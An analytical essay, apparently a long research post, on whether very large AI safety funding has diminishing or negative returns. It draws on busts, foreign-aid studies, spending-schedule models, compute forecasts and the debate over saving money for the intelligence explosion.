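Only some of the damage of 2022 is evidence that very large spending has negative returns. The complaints about free dinners and flights count, because they concerned the amount of money and how people used it. Rosenfeld published his post in April, seven months before FTX collapsed, and the dinners and flights would have bothered people even if FTX had been honest.

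The fraud damaged the movement by linking it to a man who had taken his customers' money, and much of that damage would probably have followed even if he had given a tenth as much. The harm from the broken promises is less specific to fraud, since an honest company's shares can also crash, and it grows with the number of people a donor has persuaded to change careers. Donors can largely prevent this harm by setting aside two or three years of funding in cash before asking anyone to leave a job.

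The fund lasted about nine months, which was too little time to learn whether its projects did any good. Only 15 per cent of the money it had committed by June went to AI. An honest fund that grew as quickly and survived would be a much better test.

### Overbuilding and busts

Development spending that loses money for investors can still advance AI, because researchers can use the chips in an unprofitable data centre. Progress suffers only if the loss leads to later spending cuts that outweigh what the building boom added.

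The table shows how that could happen. It assumes a returns exponent of 0.5, and the spending figures are invented.

| | Spending in year 1 | Spending in each of years 2–5 | Total spending | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady spending | 100 | 100 | 500 | 50.0 |
| Boom, then steady spending | 200 | 100 | 600 | 54.1 |
| Boom, then a mild bust | 200 | 80 | 520 | 49.9 |
| Boom, then a severe bust | 200 | 60 | 440 | 45.1 |

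After a mild bust, the industry has spent 4 per cent more than it would have at a steady rate but produced slightly less research, because each dollar added in the boom year bought less than each dollar lost in the lean years would have. If the boom-year increase caused the bust, it had a negative return, even though every dollar of it paid for useful work.

Debt makes such a bust more likely. Suppose two companies each earn $20 billion a year before interest, and one of them pays $8 billion a year to lenders. If both companies' earnings halve, the company without debt still has $10 billion to spend on research and construction. The indebted company has $2 billion, down 83 per cent from $12 billion. It may have to cancel research that would have paid off, and nervous lenders may also charge healthy companies higher interest.

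AI companies have been borrowing more. Wells reports that Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025. Meta arranged $29 billion for one data-centre expansion, of which $26 billion was debt. If that project lost more than about 10 per cent of its value, it would be worth less than its debt. xAI financed a $20 billion purchase of chips with up to $12.5 billion of debt.

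The largest companies still look able to withstand a fall in demand. The five that Murugaboopathy examined have capital spending only slightly above their operating cash flow, and they could close the gap by slowing construction a little. A smaller company that borrows to build data centres for one or two customers is much more exposed. Wells warns that losses could spread to pension funds and insurers if AI investments fail. The 2026 figures show that this risk has grown, but not that a bust has begun or that a bust would reduce research.

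A bust may also leave useful equipment behind. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than they could sell. Many went bankrupt, and internet companies later used the cables at low prices. If AI developers went bankrupt, new owners would get their data centres for much less and could charge lower rents. Universities and safety groups might then be able to afford computing that is too expensive for them today.

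How much this helps depends on what the money bought. Buildings and power connections can last for decades, like the cables, but AI chips lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear. Chips left idle for three years would therefore be less useful afterward than cable left unused for as long. The table above leaves out any benefit from leftover equipment, so it makes booms look somewhat worse than they are.

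### Evidence from foreign aid

Economists have tested for negative returns in foreign aid, where some countries receive very large sums relative to their economies. The World Bank report *Assessing Aid* had assumed that aid begins to do harm above a certain level. Lensink and White (2001) tested this in *Are there negative returns to aid?* and found evidence of negative returns at high levels of aid. But the result depended on which countries they included and how they set up the model, and aid seemed to become harmful at a much higher level than the World Bank had assumed.

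The usual test fits a curve with a squared term:

economic growth = m × h + n × h² + other factors

h is aid as a percentage of the recipient's GDP. If m is positive and n is negative, growth rises with aid up to a turning point at −m/(2n) and falls beyond it. At twice the turning point, aid has no net effect on growth. With invented values of 0.24 for m and −0.01 for n, the turning point is 12 per cent of GDP, where aid adds 1.44 percentage points to annual growth. At 20 per cent it adds 0.8 points, and at 30 per cent it reduces growth by 1.8 points.

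Jensen and Paldam (2003), in *Can the new aid-growth models be replicated?*, put the turning point close to 5 per cent of GDP if aid includes only the gift element of each loan. That is about 12 per cent in official aid figures, which count such loans in full. In 2001, 24 countries received more than 12 per cent. Five received more than twice the turning point, so according to the model they would have grown faster with no aid.

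But these estimates came from 56 countries and about a third of the available data. When Jensen and Paldam used as much of the data as they could, the pattern disappeared. They also tried a method that estimates the shape of the curve from the data. It produced a hump for the original 56 countries, but the shape changed from one data set to another, and aid had no statistically significant effect in most of them.

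A squared term can also produce a turning point that isn't there, because the equation above can describe diminishing returns only with a curve that eventually falls. Suppose the true benefit of aid is the square root of h, which never stops rising. A researcher who fits the equation to data from countries with aid of 0, 4 and 16 per cent of GDP will get a perfect fit, with a turning point at 14 per cent.

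Few countries receive very large amounts of aid, so one wrong figure can greatly affect the results. Aid to the Seychelles in the early 1970s was 19 per cent of GDP in one data set and minus 12.73 per cent in another. Donors may also send more money to countries that are already in trouble, which makes aid look harmful even if it helps.

Later work has not settled the question. *Are there Negative Returns to Aid?* (Nkusu, 2004) argues that Lensink and White's theoretical model fails to show how negative returns could arise. *Aid and Growth* (Rajan and Subramanian, 2005) found little robust evidence that aid affects growth in either direction. A later study, described in tralac's *Does foreign aid have a positive effect on growth?*, used the drop in aid that follows when a country's income passes a fixed threshold. Across 35 countries, it found that extra aid worth 1 per cent of national income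 raised annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. This study provides better evidence that ordinary amounts of aid help, but little evidence about the effects of extreme amounts.

The aid literature helps explain how additional money can do harm. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Clemens and Radelet (2003) describe how a sudden inflow of money can push up a country's exchange rate and make its exports too expensive. Aid projects can hire talented officials away from the government, and hundreds of donor visits a year can take up the time of those who remain. A shortage of warehouses, by contrast, lowers the return on further money by stopping a medicine programme from growing, but it doesn't damage anything that already works.

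Large amounts don't always cause these problems. Mozambique received aid of nearly 60 per cent of GDP in the early 1990s, far above the estimated turning points, and its economy then performed strongly, though recovery from civil war probably explains part of that. Clemens and Radelet (2005), in *The Millennium Challenge Account*, found that countries that had used aid well had received stable, moderately large amounts for decades. They called the idea of a brief "big-bang" programme "probably wishful thinking".

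The turning points estimated for aid cannot be applied to AI safety. Aid of 12 per cent of GDP is added to a much larger economy, whereas donations pay for most of the safety field and could multiply within a year. The effects of aid donors' hiring and visits have closer parallels, since a new funder could easily hire the best managers away from existing safety groups and fill the remaining managers' weeks with meetings.

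### Telling harm from low returns

A funder that evaluates only its own grants will usually miss the harm they do to others. Jensen and Paldam note that about half of aid projects succeeded and virtually none did harm, while researchers who studied whole countries struggled to find any benefit. If aid did damage, it must have done so mostly outside the projects. A safety funder should therefore also look at what the people hired with its grants were doing before and whether other groups lost staff.

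Funders could test whether their grants do harm by choosing some of them at random. A funder could take 200 applications of similar quality, fund half of them by lottery, and compare all 200 applicants three years later. If the funded people had achieved less, the money probably did them harm. The Future Fund partly randomised who could spend its money freely and who could only recommend grants, but it closed before it could learn much from the comparison. A lottery among applicants would not detect damage to the whole field's reputation, because that would affect both groups. To detect it, a funder could choose a set of universities at random, give generous budgets to half of their student groups, and survey other students there about AI safety.

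Small effects are very hard to detect. Suppose extra money changes a group's output by 1 per cent, up or down, and output varies by 10 per cent between groups for other reasons. A trial would need roughly 1,600 groups with the money and 1,600 without it to detect the effect reliably, and AI safety has far fewer groups than that. Funders can therefore hope to identify only large harms this way, and if the result is near zero, they will not know whether the money helped or did harm.

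An early loss may also be temporary. Wells reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, 89 per cent of whom saw no effect of AI on productivity. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that firms have to spend heavily on training and reorganisation before they benefit from a new technology, so measured productivity can fall at first and rise later. New safety groups may likewise get less done at first, while experienced staff train newcomers.

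A funder can learn as much about whether spending does harm by reducing it as by increasing it. If the funder ends a programme that merely wasted money, the rest of the field will carry on much as before. If the programme was doing harm, other groups should find it easier to hire, or people who had stayed away from the field should start to return. The funder would have to end the programme gradually and with plenty of warning, because a sudden cut also causes damage.

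## What each shape implies for forecasts and spending schedules

In PierreChuzeville's scenario, spending jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 (16.7 times as much), which shows how far apart the curves can be. This illustration counts the field's progress in 2027 as 1 and gives every curve Cook and Corlouer's returns exponent of 0.3.

On the power curve, progress in 2028 is 16.7^0.3, or 2.33, times progress in 2027. If the field can use only $0.92 billion, which is 2.24 times the 2027 total, the multiple is 1.27. For the hump-shaped curve, suppose that each $0.41 billion past the first $0.92 billion lowers that multiple by 0.02. The budget contains 14.4 such steps, which lower the multiple by 0.29, to 0.99, so the field spends nearly 17 times as much as in 2027 and makes slightly less progress. The figure of 0.02 is invented, and half that reduction would give a multiple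 of 1.13.

| Spent in the year | Power curve | Capped curve | Hump-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.41 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $0.60 billion | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| $0.92 billion | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| $2.00 billion | 1.61 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| $4.00 billion | 1.98 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| $6.84 billion | 2.33 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The curve also determines which other uncertainties matter. In PierreChuzeville's model, each percentage point of Anthropic that its founders own adds about $326 million a year to safety funding. On the power curve, one more point would raise progress in 2028 by 1.4 per cent. On the capped curve it would not change progress that year, and on the hump-shaped curve it would reduce it slightly. For someone who believes in a cap, estimating the field's capacity is therefore more useful than estimating the donors' wealth.

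The two shapes also give different forecasts for the years after the jump. Funding in the scenario stays flat from 2028, so on the power curve progress rises to 2.33 that year and stays there. With a cap that rises by 50 per cent a year, progress climbs from 1.27 in 2028 to 2.07 in 2032 and reaches 2.33 in 2033. Between 2028 and 2032 the field makes a total of 8.2 times its 2027 progress under the cap, compared with 11.6 times on the power curve, but donors still hold the money that the field could not use.

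### Telling the curves apart

The three columns in the table are identical up to $0.92 billion, so even a perfect record of the field up to 2027 would fit all three equally well. This is partly because the capped and hump-shaped curves here are the power curve with a sharp bend.

Smooth curves can be just as hard to tell apart. An example is the pair x^0.3 and x^0.5 − 0.18(x − 1), where x is a year's spending as a multiple of the 2027 budget. Between $0.41 billion and $0.92 billion, the two curves differ by at most about half a per cent, and no measure of research progress is that accurate. But the second curve peaks at $3.2 billion, and at $6.84 billion its value is 1.26, compared with 2.33 for the first.

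Data from beyond the bend would help, and a funder could get some without spending the full amount. If the field spent $2 billion in one year, the power curve would predict 26 per cent more progress than the capped curve, a difference that a careful evaluation might detect. The capped and hump-shaped curves would differ by only 4 per cent, so the funder would learn little about whether the extra money did harm. At $4 billion, those two curves would differ by 13 per cent. A funder who raises spending in steps can therefore find out fairly cheaply that returns have stopped, but would have to spend more to learn that they have turned negative.

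A funder can also compare its worst grants with its average ones. On a power curve with an exponent of 0.3, the last dollar always achieves 30 per cent as much as the average dollar. Grantmakers could rank their grants when they approve them, and outsiders could score the results a few years later. If the lowest-ranked grants scored about 30 per cent of the average at every budget, that would support the power curve. If their scores fell towards zero as the budget grew, that would suggest a cap. These scores would not reveal a sudden cap until the budget reached it. The test also assumes that grantmakers can rank projects correctly, which is doubtful in a young field.

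Within months of a field reaching its capacity, its organisations should be holding unspent grants and advertising posts they can't fill. These signs show that money is no longer the main limit, but not whether the money will be useful in two years or never.

Comparing different parts of the field might be the most practical way to estimate the curve. If funders multiply the budget for one kind of research by ten and the budget for another by two, the difference in results is evidence about the curve's shape. But funders usually give the larger increase to the area that looks more promising, which would make returns appear to diminish more slowly than they do. They could avoid this by choosing at random which of several equally promising areas to expand first.

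### A fund spent over two years

The shape of the curve also affects how quickly a donor should spend. Suppose a donor has a fund of M to spend over two years, and there is a probability p that AGI arrives before the second year begins. Spending in the first year is useful either way, but spending in the second is useful only if AGI has not yet arrived. With x₁ spent in the first year and x₂ in the second, the donor wants to maximise:

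x₁^η + (1 − p) × x₂^η

At the best split, moving a dollar from one year to the other makes no difference, so the marginal return in the first year equals 1 − p times the marginal return in the second. Solving for the ratio gives:

x₁ / x₂ = (1 / (1 − p))^(1 / (1 − η))

If p is 0.5 and η is 0.3, the ratio is 2.7, and 73 per cent of the fund goes in the first year.

| Chance that AGI arrives before year two | First-year share if η = 0.1 | If η = 0.3 | If η = 0.6 |
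|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 58% | 64% |
| 50% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 80% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

Steeply diminishing returns favour a more even split, because the first dollars spent each year then achieve much more than the last. Small departures from the best split lose little value. With p at 0.5 and η at 0.3, the best first-year share is 73 per cent. Splitting the money equally loses only about 2 per cent of the possible value, while spending everything in the first year loses 20 per cent. If the savings earned 20 per cent interest before the second year, the best first-year share would fall only to 71 per cent.

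If there is a cap, and the field can use at most 40 per cent of M in a year, the donor should spend 40 per cent in each year and keep the remaining 20 per cent for a third year or another cause. This holds for any p below 1, because money above the cap achieves nothing in either year. A donor who followed the power curve and spent 73 per cent in the first year would waste 33 per cent of the fund and have 27 per cent left for the second. The total result would be about 4 per cent worse than if the donor had spent 40 per cent in each year.

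Under a hump-shaped curve, spending past the peak is worse than not spending the money. Suppose the peak is also at 40 per cent of M, and each further 10 per cent takes away 0.02 units, where one unit is what the whole fund would achieve in one year on the power curve. The plan to spend 73 per cent and then 27 per cent now achieves 9 per cent less than spending 40 per cent in each year. Spending the remaining 20 per cent in either year would reduce the total, even if AGI arrives and the donor never gets another chance to use it. A rule that forces a charity to spend its whole fund by a deadline would therefore do harm, whereas under a cap it would only waste money.

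### Spending that raises next year's limit

The case for saving weakens if early spending makes the field larger. Suppose the cap is 20 per cent of M in each year and p is again 0.5. If the donor does nothing to expand the field, they spend 40 per cent over the two years and have no use for the rest. If they also spend 20 per cent on recruiting and training in the first year, the second year's cap rises from 20 to 60 per cent. First-year spending then doubles to 40 per cent, the donor uses the whole fund, and the expected result is 13 per cent better.

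But training takes up experienced researchers' time. In this example, the plan is worthwhile only if research in the first year falls by less than about 20 per cent. If the chance of AGI arriving before the second year were 80 per cent instead of 50, the limit would be 8 per cent. The case for building capacity is therefore weakest when AGI is likely to arrive soon, which is also when donors are most eager to spend.

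Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* that work aimed at an early arrival of AGI also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AGI arrives later. It adds that some work benefits from an early start, such as developing AI safety research in China, which will probably take a long time. A model that treats each year's cap as fixed leaves out both benefits.

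*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, a forum post, advises donors to spend nothing on research while AGI is very unlikely within the decade. This is reasonable if money can buy research at any time. But if a field's capacity depends on its past spending, donors who wait may have a large fund and few people to give it to.

In PierreChuzeville's scenario, the cap on what the field can absorb grows by about half each year. If it doubled every year from $0.92 billion instead, the field could absorb the full $6.84 billion in 2031 rather than 2033, and the unspent backlog would be about a third smaller. If AGI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year from 2028, money held until 2031 would have a 51 per cent chance of still being useful, compared with 33 per cent for money held until 2033. It is unknown whether any amount of money could double the cap every year.

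### An S-shaped chance of success

The returns discussed so far are in research progress, but donors ultimately care about the chance that AGI goes well. In Cook and Corlouer's model, that chance follows an S-shaped curve as research progresses, so a field with diminishing returns in research can have increasing returns overall if the chance starts low and the curve is steep enough.

The table gives an extreme example with invented figures. Spending x billion dollars produces x^0.3 units of research, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(7 − 4x^0.3)).

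| | Research added | Chance of success afterwards | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1.00 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| Second | 0.23 | 11.2% | 6.4 |
| Third | 0.16 | 19.2% | 8.0 |
| Fourth | 0.13 | 28.1% | 9.0 |
| Fifth | 0.10 | 37.3% | 9.2 |
| Sixth | 0.09 | 46.2% | 8.8 |
| Seventh | 0.08 | 54.3% | 8.1 |

The fifth billion produces only a tenth as much research as the first but adds twice as much to the chance of success. A donor who stopped after the first billion because research returns had fallen sharply would miss the spending that raises that chance the most.

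Increasing returns require a year's money to have a very large effect. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If B is the amount that the year's spending adds to the natural logarithm of the odds, and Q is the resulting chance of success, returns increase only while:

B × (1 − 2Q) > (1 − η) / η

With η at 0.3, the right-hand side is 2.33. If the chance of success starts at 10 per cent, B must exceed 2.9, so one year's spending would have to multiply the odds of success by more than 18. A typical year does far less because it adds only a little to the research the field has built up over two decades. If $1 billion raised the chance from 10 to 10.9 per cent, $10 billion would raise it to about 12 per cent. Ten times the money would produce 2.1 times the gain, almost the same as the 2.0 times for research alone.

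The S-shaped curve is therefore a better argument for high spending over many years than for a single enormous budget. Money spent above a cap is still wasted under an S-shaped curve, because it adds no research. On the falling part of a hump-shaped curve, the S shape makes the harm from overspending worse, because a field in the steep middle of the S loses the most from a setback.

### What better estimates of the AGI date are worth

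Two months after the original model appeared, Cook (2022) asked in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken belief about when AGI will arrive. He compared a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). He measured the gain as the increase in the discounted chance of success when the funder switches to the best spending schedule for the correct forecast.

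A funder who was nearly certain of the medium forecast, and then learned that the short one was right, would gain 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the opposite correction. But the post's list of results has wrong confidence in the short forecast as the worse mistake, so it is unclear which error does more damage. Cook says he is less confident in these results than in the earlier ones.

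When a funder's confidence in one of the forecasts changes by less than 10 percentage points, revising the spending schedule barely improves it. Cook also argues that the field was spending so little that spending more made sense under both forecasts, so a funder could raise the budget without first choosing between them.

These results use the same power curve as the original model. A cap would make the date of AGI less important. In the two-year example without a cap, a donor who thinks p is 0.2 when it is 0.8 could do 7 per cent better by learning the true value, and a donor who makes the opposite mistake could do 8 per cent better. With the cap at 40 per cent of M, both donors should spend 40 per cent a year, so better forecasts would not help them. Forecasts would still matter for deciding how much to invest in raising the cap.

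### From dollars to compute to capability

A forecast of AI progress based on spending has at least two links. Money buys compute, and compute makes AI more capable, directly through training and indirectly through experiments that lead to better algorithms. *GATE* adds a third link, from effective compute to the share of work that AI can do. If any of these links has a flat segment, where more input produces no more output, a forecast that ignores it will predict progress that is too fast.

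*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) traces the first two links for the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the compute that companies used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

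Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute, not labour, limits progress in algorithms. Including human researchers in the model changes the forecast little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, the time horizon would grow 45 per cent more slowly instead of 50 per cent. The larger risk to the forecast is that AI could improve its own algorithms with little extra compute, which they rule out by assumption. Progress could then continue at full speed even if spending levelled off.

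Their estimates imply that ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If experiments also get ten times the compute, and researchers have had time to use the results to improve the algorithms, the horizon becomes 7.7 times as long. A company whose compute suddenly rose tenfold would probably end its first year between the two.

But ten times the money may not buy ten times the compute. Whitfill and colleagues convert dollars into compute by assuming that the amount each dollar buys rises at its historical rate, however fast the budget grows. Their web tool accepts any spending path, including a tenfold rise in a single year. If a chip shortage meant that ten times the money bought only twice the compute, the time horizon would eventually become 1.8 times as long instead of 7.7 times. The forecast would then be too high by two doublings,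 or about 14 months of progress at the 2019–2025 pace.

Lead times cause a different error from supply caps. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, orders 900 more, and needs 500 to reach some milestone. If the order takes two years to arrive, the company reaches the milestone two years late but gets everything it paid for. If suppliers can deliver only 100 units a year at any price, the company takes four years to reach 500 and has to keep paying throughout. A forecaster can correct for a lead time by moving the date later, but a cap also requires reducing the amount of compute that the money buys. Contracts help distinguish the two, since a delayed order has a delivery date and a quantity, while a bidding war changes only the price.

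Epoch AI notes that models such as GATE do not explicitly include most delays of this sort. Another delay follows the discovery of a better algorithm. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, a forum post, points out that a company has to train a model with the new algorithm before it benefits. A simple formula that multiplies all past compute by today's algorithmic efficiency implies that the discovery improved training runs that ended years ago. In a year of very high research spending, the result would include gains that the company's models don't yet have.

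### Why a slowdown delays later milestones more

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, which the press had reported. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model then predicts that AI agents will reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. It predicts that they will reach 80 per cent seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

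A slowdown in investment delays harder milestones more, because AI passes the easier ones before the slowdown begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone one doubling past the 2028 level arrives seven months late, and one six doublings past it arrives three and a half years late. The slowdown could therefore have almost no effect on a forecast for 2028 and a large effect on one for 2035.

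These dates may be too late, because the time horizon has recently grown faster. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and AI research, put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that pace, more milestones would arrive before the slowdown, which would also shorten the delays.

The curves are also hard to tell apart in data on compute and the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues tested the link using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of compute. On a chart where each step multiplies the amount, a straight line accounted for 94.9 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. A line that bent downwards accounted for 97.2 per cent, only slightly more.

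The slowdown in spending delays week-long tasks by two years if the line is straight and by seven if it is bent. The data span a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, much wider than the range available to safety funders, but are still not enough to tell which line is right. They also come from only two families of models, and the researchers do not regard them as decisive.

### How forecasters treat investment after 2027

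Past forecasts went wrong partly because they underestimated the inputs. With its original settings, Tom Davidson's model of AI development put AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for the actual growth in compute and algorithms, both faster than expected, moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Overestimating investment over the next few years could throw a forecast off by just as much in the other direction.

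The AI Futures Project expects growth in compute and staff to slow eventually as companies reach limits on chips, investment, recruitment and energy. In its December 2025 model, lower projections for compute and staff delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman AI coder by about a year. Changes in how it modelled AI's contribution to research added about two years.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) still used the projections from December, although one of the group's forecasters had since become more optimistic about investment. Its dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments. The update adds a forecast based on revenue, which the group models as a function of the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than time, so that a slowdown in building data centres would affect the forecast. The leading company's revenue has risen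 tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected that growth to slow soon and used current growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year.

Ten times the effective compute also adds about 15 points to the index, so revenue has risen roughly in proportion to effective compute. On these figures, an investor's returns have not diminished, even though each extra point on the index takes more compute than the last. Other factors also raised revenue, including the growing share of compute that companies use to serve customers, and the pattern may not last. If it did, the investor's main worry would be that an extra dollar might stop buying more compute.

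Some researchers expected compute growth to slow sooner. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* thought the compute used in the largest training runs would grow by less than fivefold a year over the following two years, because data centres take so long to build. He accepted that a company could keep up the pace if it used all of a site such as Stargate for one very long run.

Financial forecasters have mostly been raising their forecasts. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment will total around $1 trillion worldwide in 2026 and projects it through 2028, but says that when growth will slow is a key uncertainty. The Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro raised its forecast of data-centre spending in 2030 from $1.7 trillion in February to more than $3 trillion in August. Gartner, another research firm, raised its 2030 forecast for data-centre systems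 by 58 per cent in a single quarter.

Even the higher forecasts imply much slower growth in spending. If data-centre spending in 2026 is about $1 trillion, a rough estimate based on the Goldman Sachs figure, it needs to grow by only 32 per cent a year to reach $3 trillion in 2030. By comparison, the four largest technology companies increased their capital spending by 84 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If we assume that a dollar also buys 35 per cent more computing each year, annual growth in compute would fall from about 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would then double about every six.

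Part of the increase in these forecasts comes from higher prices. Dell'Oro cited higher commodity costs, along with larger spending plans and more power capacity. If higher prices absorbed 35 per cent of the extra money, as they seem to have done in Microsoft's plan for 2026, a forecast that rose from $1.7 trillion to $3 trillion would represent about 50 per cent more equipment instead of 76 per cent. The share could be smaller by 2030, because chip makers and power companies will have had time to expand. A forecaster predicting capability should therefore start from expected deliveries of chips and power, and use spending mainly to estimate what companies will order next.

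## How and why expert intuitions differ

When Cook and Corlouer published their model in October 2022, one reader described having three conflicting reactions. The first was delight that funders could gain 5 to 35 per cent more lifetime impact just by lowering their bar for grants. The second was that 35 per cent was small and funders should look for bigger mistakes to correct. The third was that lowering the bar so far would clearly be a terrible idea, so some part of the model must be wrong. The reader leaned towards the first reaction over the second and didn't say how much weight the third deserved.

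Someone then asked the reader whether the marginal returns to much higher spending would be a lot smaller, roughly zero or negative. The reader, who had apparently not considered this before, decided on negative because the movement might get a reputation for being "ridiculously profligate". Another explanation the reader offered was that perhaps funders were already paying for everything that looked good on balance, whereas the model assumes an endless supply of projects of falling quality.

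The fear about reputation implies a hump-shaped curve. Running out of good projects implies a capped curve, but only if funders can leave the excess money unspent. If they have to spend it, they will fund projects they have already judged harmful on balance, and returns will turn negative.

By Manifund's count, the field's giving in 2026 should exceed the $1.4 billion a year in Cook and Corlouer's steepest schedule. That growth took four years, so it does not show that the reader was wrong about a sudden jump. The fear about reputation also persists. In December 2025, a commenter on the forum post *the funding conversation we left unfinished* worried that the old discomfort with showy spending would get much worse when large sums arrived again. Another was more concerned about the conflicts of interest that would come with money from people inside the AI industry.

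### Saving money for the intelligence explosion

In 2026 the debate shifted to when large donors should give. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks they should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would do most AI research and progress would become extremely fast. He discussed the idea with Tom Davidson, his colleague at Forethought, in the organization's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* Both described the research as early-stage.

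According to Forethought's summary, a donor who takes advanced AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold, because the market does not seem to have priced it in. AI that can fully replace human staff would also remove the hiring problem that makes organisations hard to expand today. A donor could then have AI systems research neglected problems, such as defences against engineered diseases, or fields that need only thought, such as population ethics. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

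MacAskill's case for waiting depends heavily on AI labour making the returns curve much straighter than it is now, because the investment gains would not be enough on their own. Suppose one donor supplies all of a field's money and spends it in a single year, either now or later. If the money grows tenfold and the returns exponent is 0.3, spending later achieves only twice as much, so waiting is better only if the money has more than a 50 per cent chance of still being useful. With hundredfold growth, the threshold is 25 per cent. If the exponent is 1, as it might be once a donor can buy labour as easily as electricity, the threshold for tenfold growth is 10 per cent.

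He and Davidson also discussed reasons for doubt. Other people's new money might crowd out the donor's, overspending might attract grifters, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities for giving. A donor's values could drift during the wait, so they considered handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. They thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors, probably because a small donor can put everything into the best existing projects without reaching their capacity limits.

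MacAskill's largest worry about his own argument is that donors may only be able to learn how to give well on a large scale by funding projects and seeing what happens, a process AI labour could not speed up. If so, a donor who had waited would enter the intelligence explosion with an enormous fund and little practice.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, the funding platform Manifund replies to MacAskill after seeing a draft of his argument. By Manifund's account, he suggested that a large donor might give 5 per cent of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30 to 50 per cent. For a donor with $10 billion, giving at an even rate from August 2026, MacAskill's figure comes to about $150 million a year and Manifund's to $0.9–1.5 billion. Manifund's annual rate is therefore about 9 to 15 per cent, within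 the 5 to 35 per cent that Cook and Corlouer recommended. MacAskill's is about 1.5 per cent, below even the 3 per cent that they thought too low.

The two sides agree on more than these numbers suggest. Manifund quotes MacAskill as wanting donors to take the good opportunities that exist now, which he puts at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". He also thinks the best use of money today is often whatever will let donors give more, faster and better at the crucial time. Manifund partly accepts this, but believes ordinary grants already prepare donors in this way. New organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn people's trust, and funders need results to evaluate before they can improve.

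Manifund also doubts that a donor can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones and do it well. It names the billionaire MacKenzie Scott as the classic example, but offers no evidence about what her grants achieved. Its case for giving sooner is therefore partly an argument against waiting to give an enormous amount in a single year. As an illustration, if a donor could at most double their annual giving each year without losing quality, they would need about six years to go from $150 million to $10 billion a year, but a little over three if they started from $1 billion. By the end of a two-year intelligence explosion, the donor who started at $150 million would be giving $0.6 billion a year, and the one who started at $1 billion would be giving $4 billion.

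Manifund is less convincing about where the money could go today. It points out that the 2026 US elections will cost $20 billion, offers to hand out $100 million through its own regranting programme, and suggests buying Hampshire College, a small college in Massachusetts. These examples, some of them plainly jokes, show that a donor can spend hundreds of millions of dollars very quickly, but not what the spending would achieve.

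Manifund also objects that a donor who waits for better AI and then gives it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment is simply letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still have some power, and increase the use of AI gradually. This objection doesn't depend on the returns curve, so someone who expected excellent returns from AI-run philanthropy could still reject the plan because of it.

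The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers", as quoted by a reader, Denkenberger, in an August 2026 comment on the forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Mowshowitz expects saved money to be far less useful later, because by then people will be dead, will have already lost, or will be winning with plenty of funding and few chances left to change the outcome.

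### Calls for the OpenAI Foundation to spend more

Other people want much more spending immediately, and the OpenAI Foundation is an obvious target for their criticism. A forum writer argued in 2026 that everyone should consider the $1 billion it planned to spend that year far too little. Its stake in OpenAI was then worth over $150 billion, so it would give more than $7 billion a year if it had to pay out 5 per cent of its assets, as an ordinary endowed foundation does. The writer would be satisfied with $25 billion over two years.

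The argument is meant to hold whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing, the foundation's wealth will grow faster than it can give money away. If the company builds AI that transforms the world, the money may no longer matter. If the shares crash, the foundation will have lost the chance to give that wealth away.

A reader asked whether grantees wouldn't rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. The writer replied that, at that growth rate, the foundation could give away $20 billion every year and still use up only about 13 per cent of its eventual endowment. The figure is nearer 25 per cent if the foundation sells the shares at the start of each year, but the argument still holds. Spending a large part of $15 trillion later would also be far harder than spending $20 billion now.

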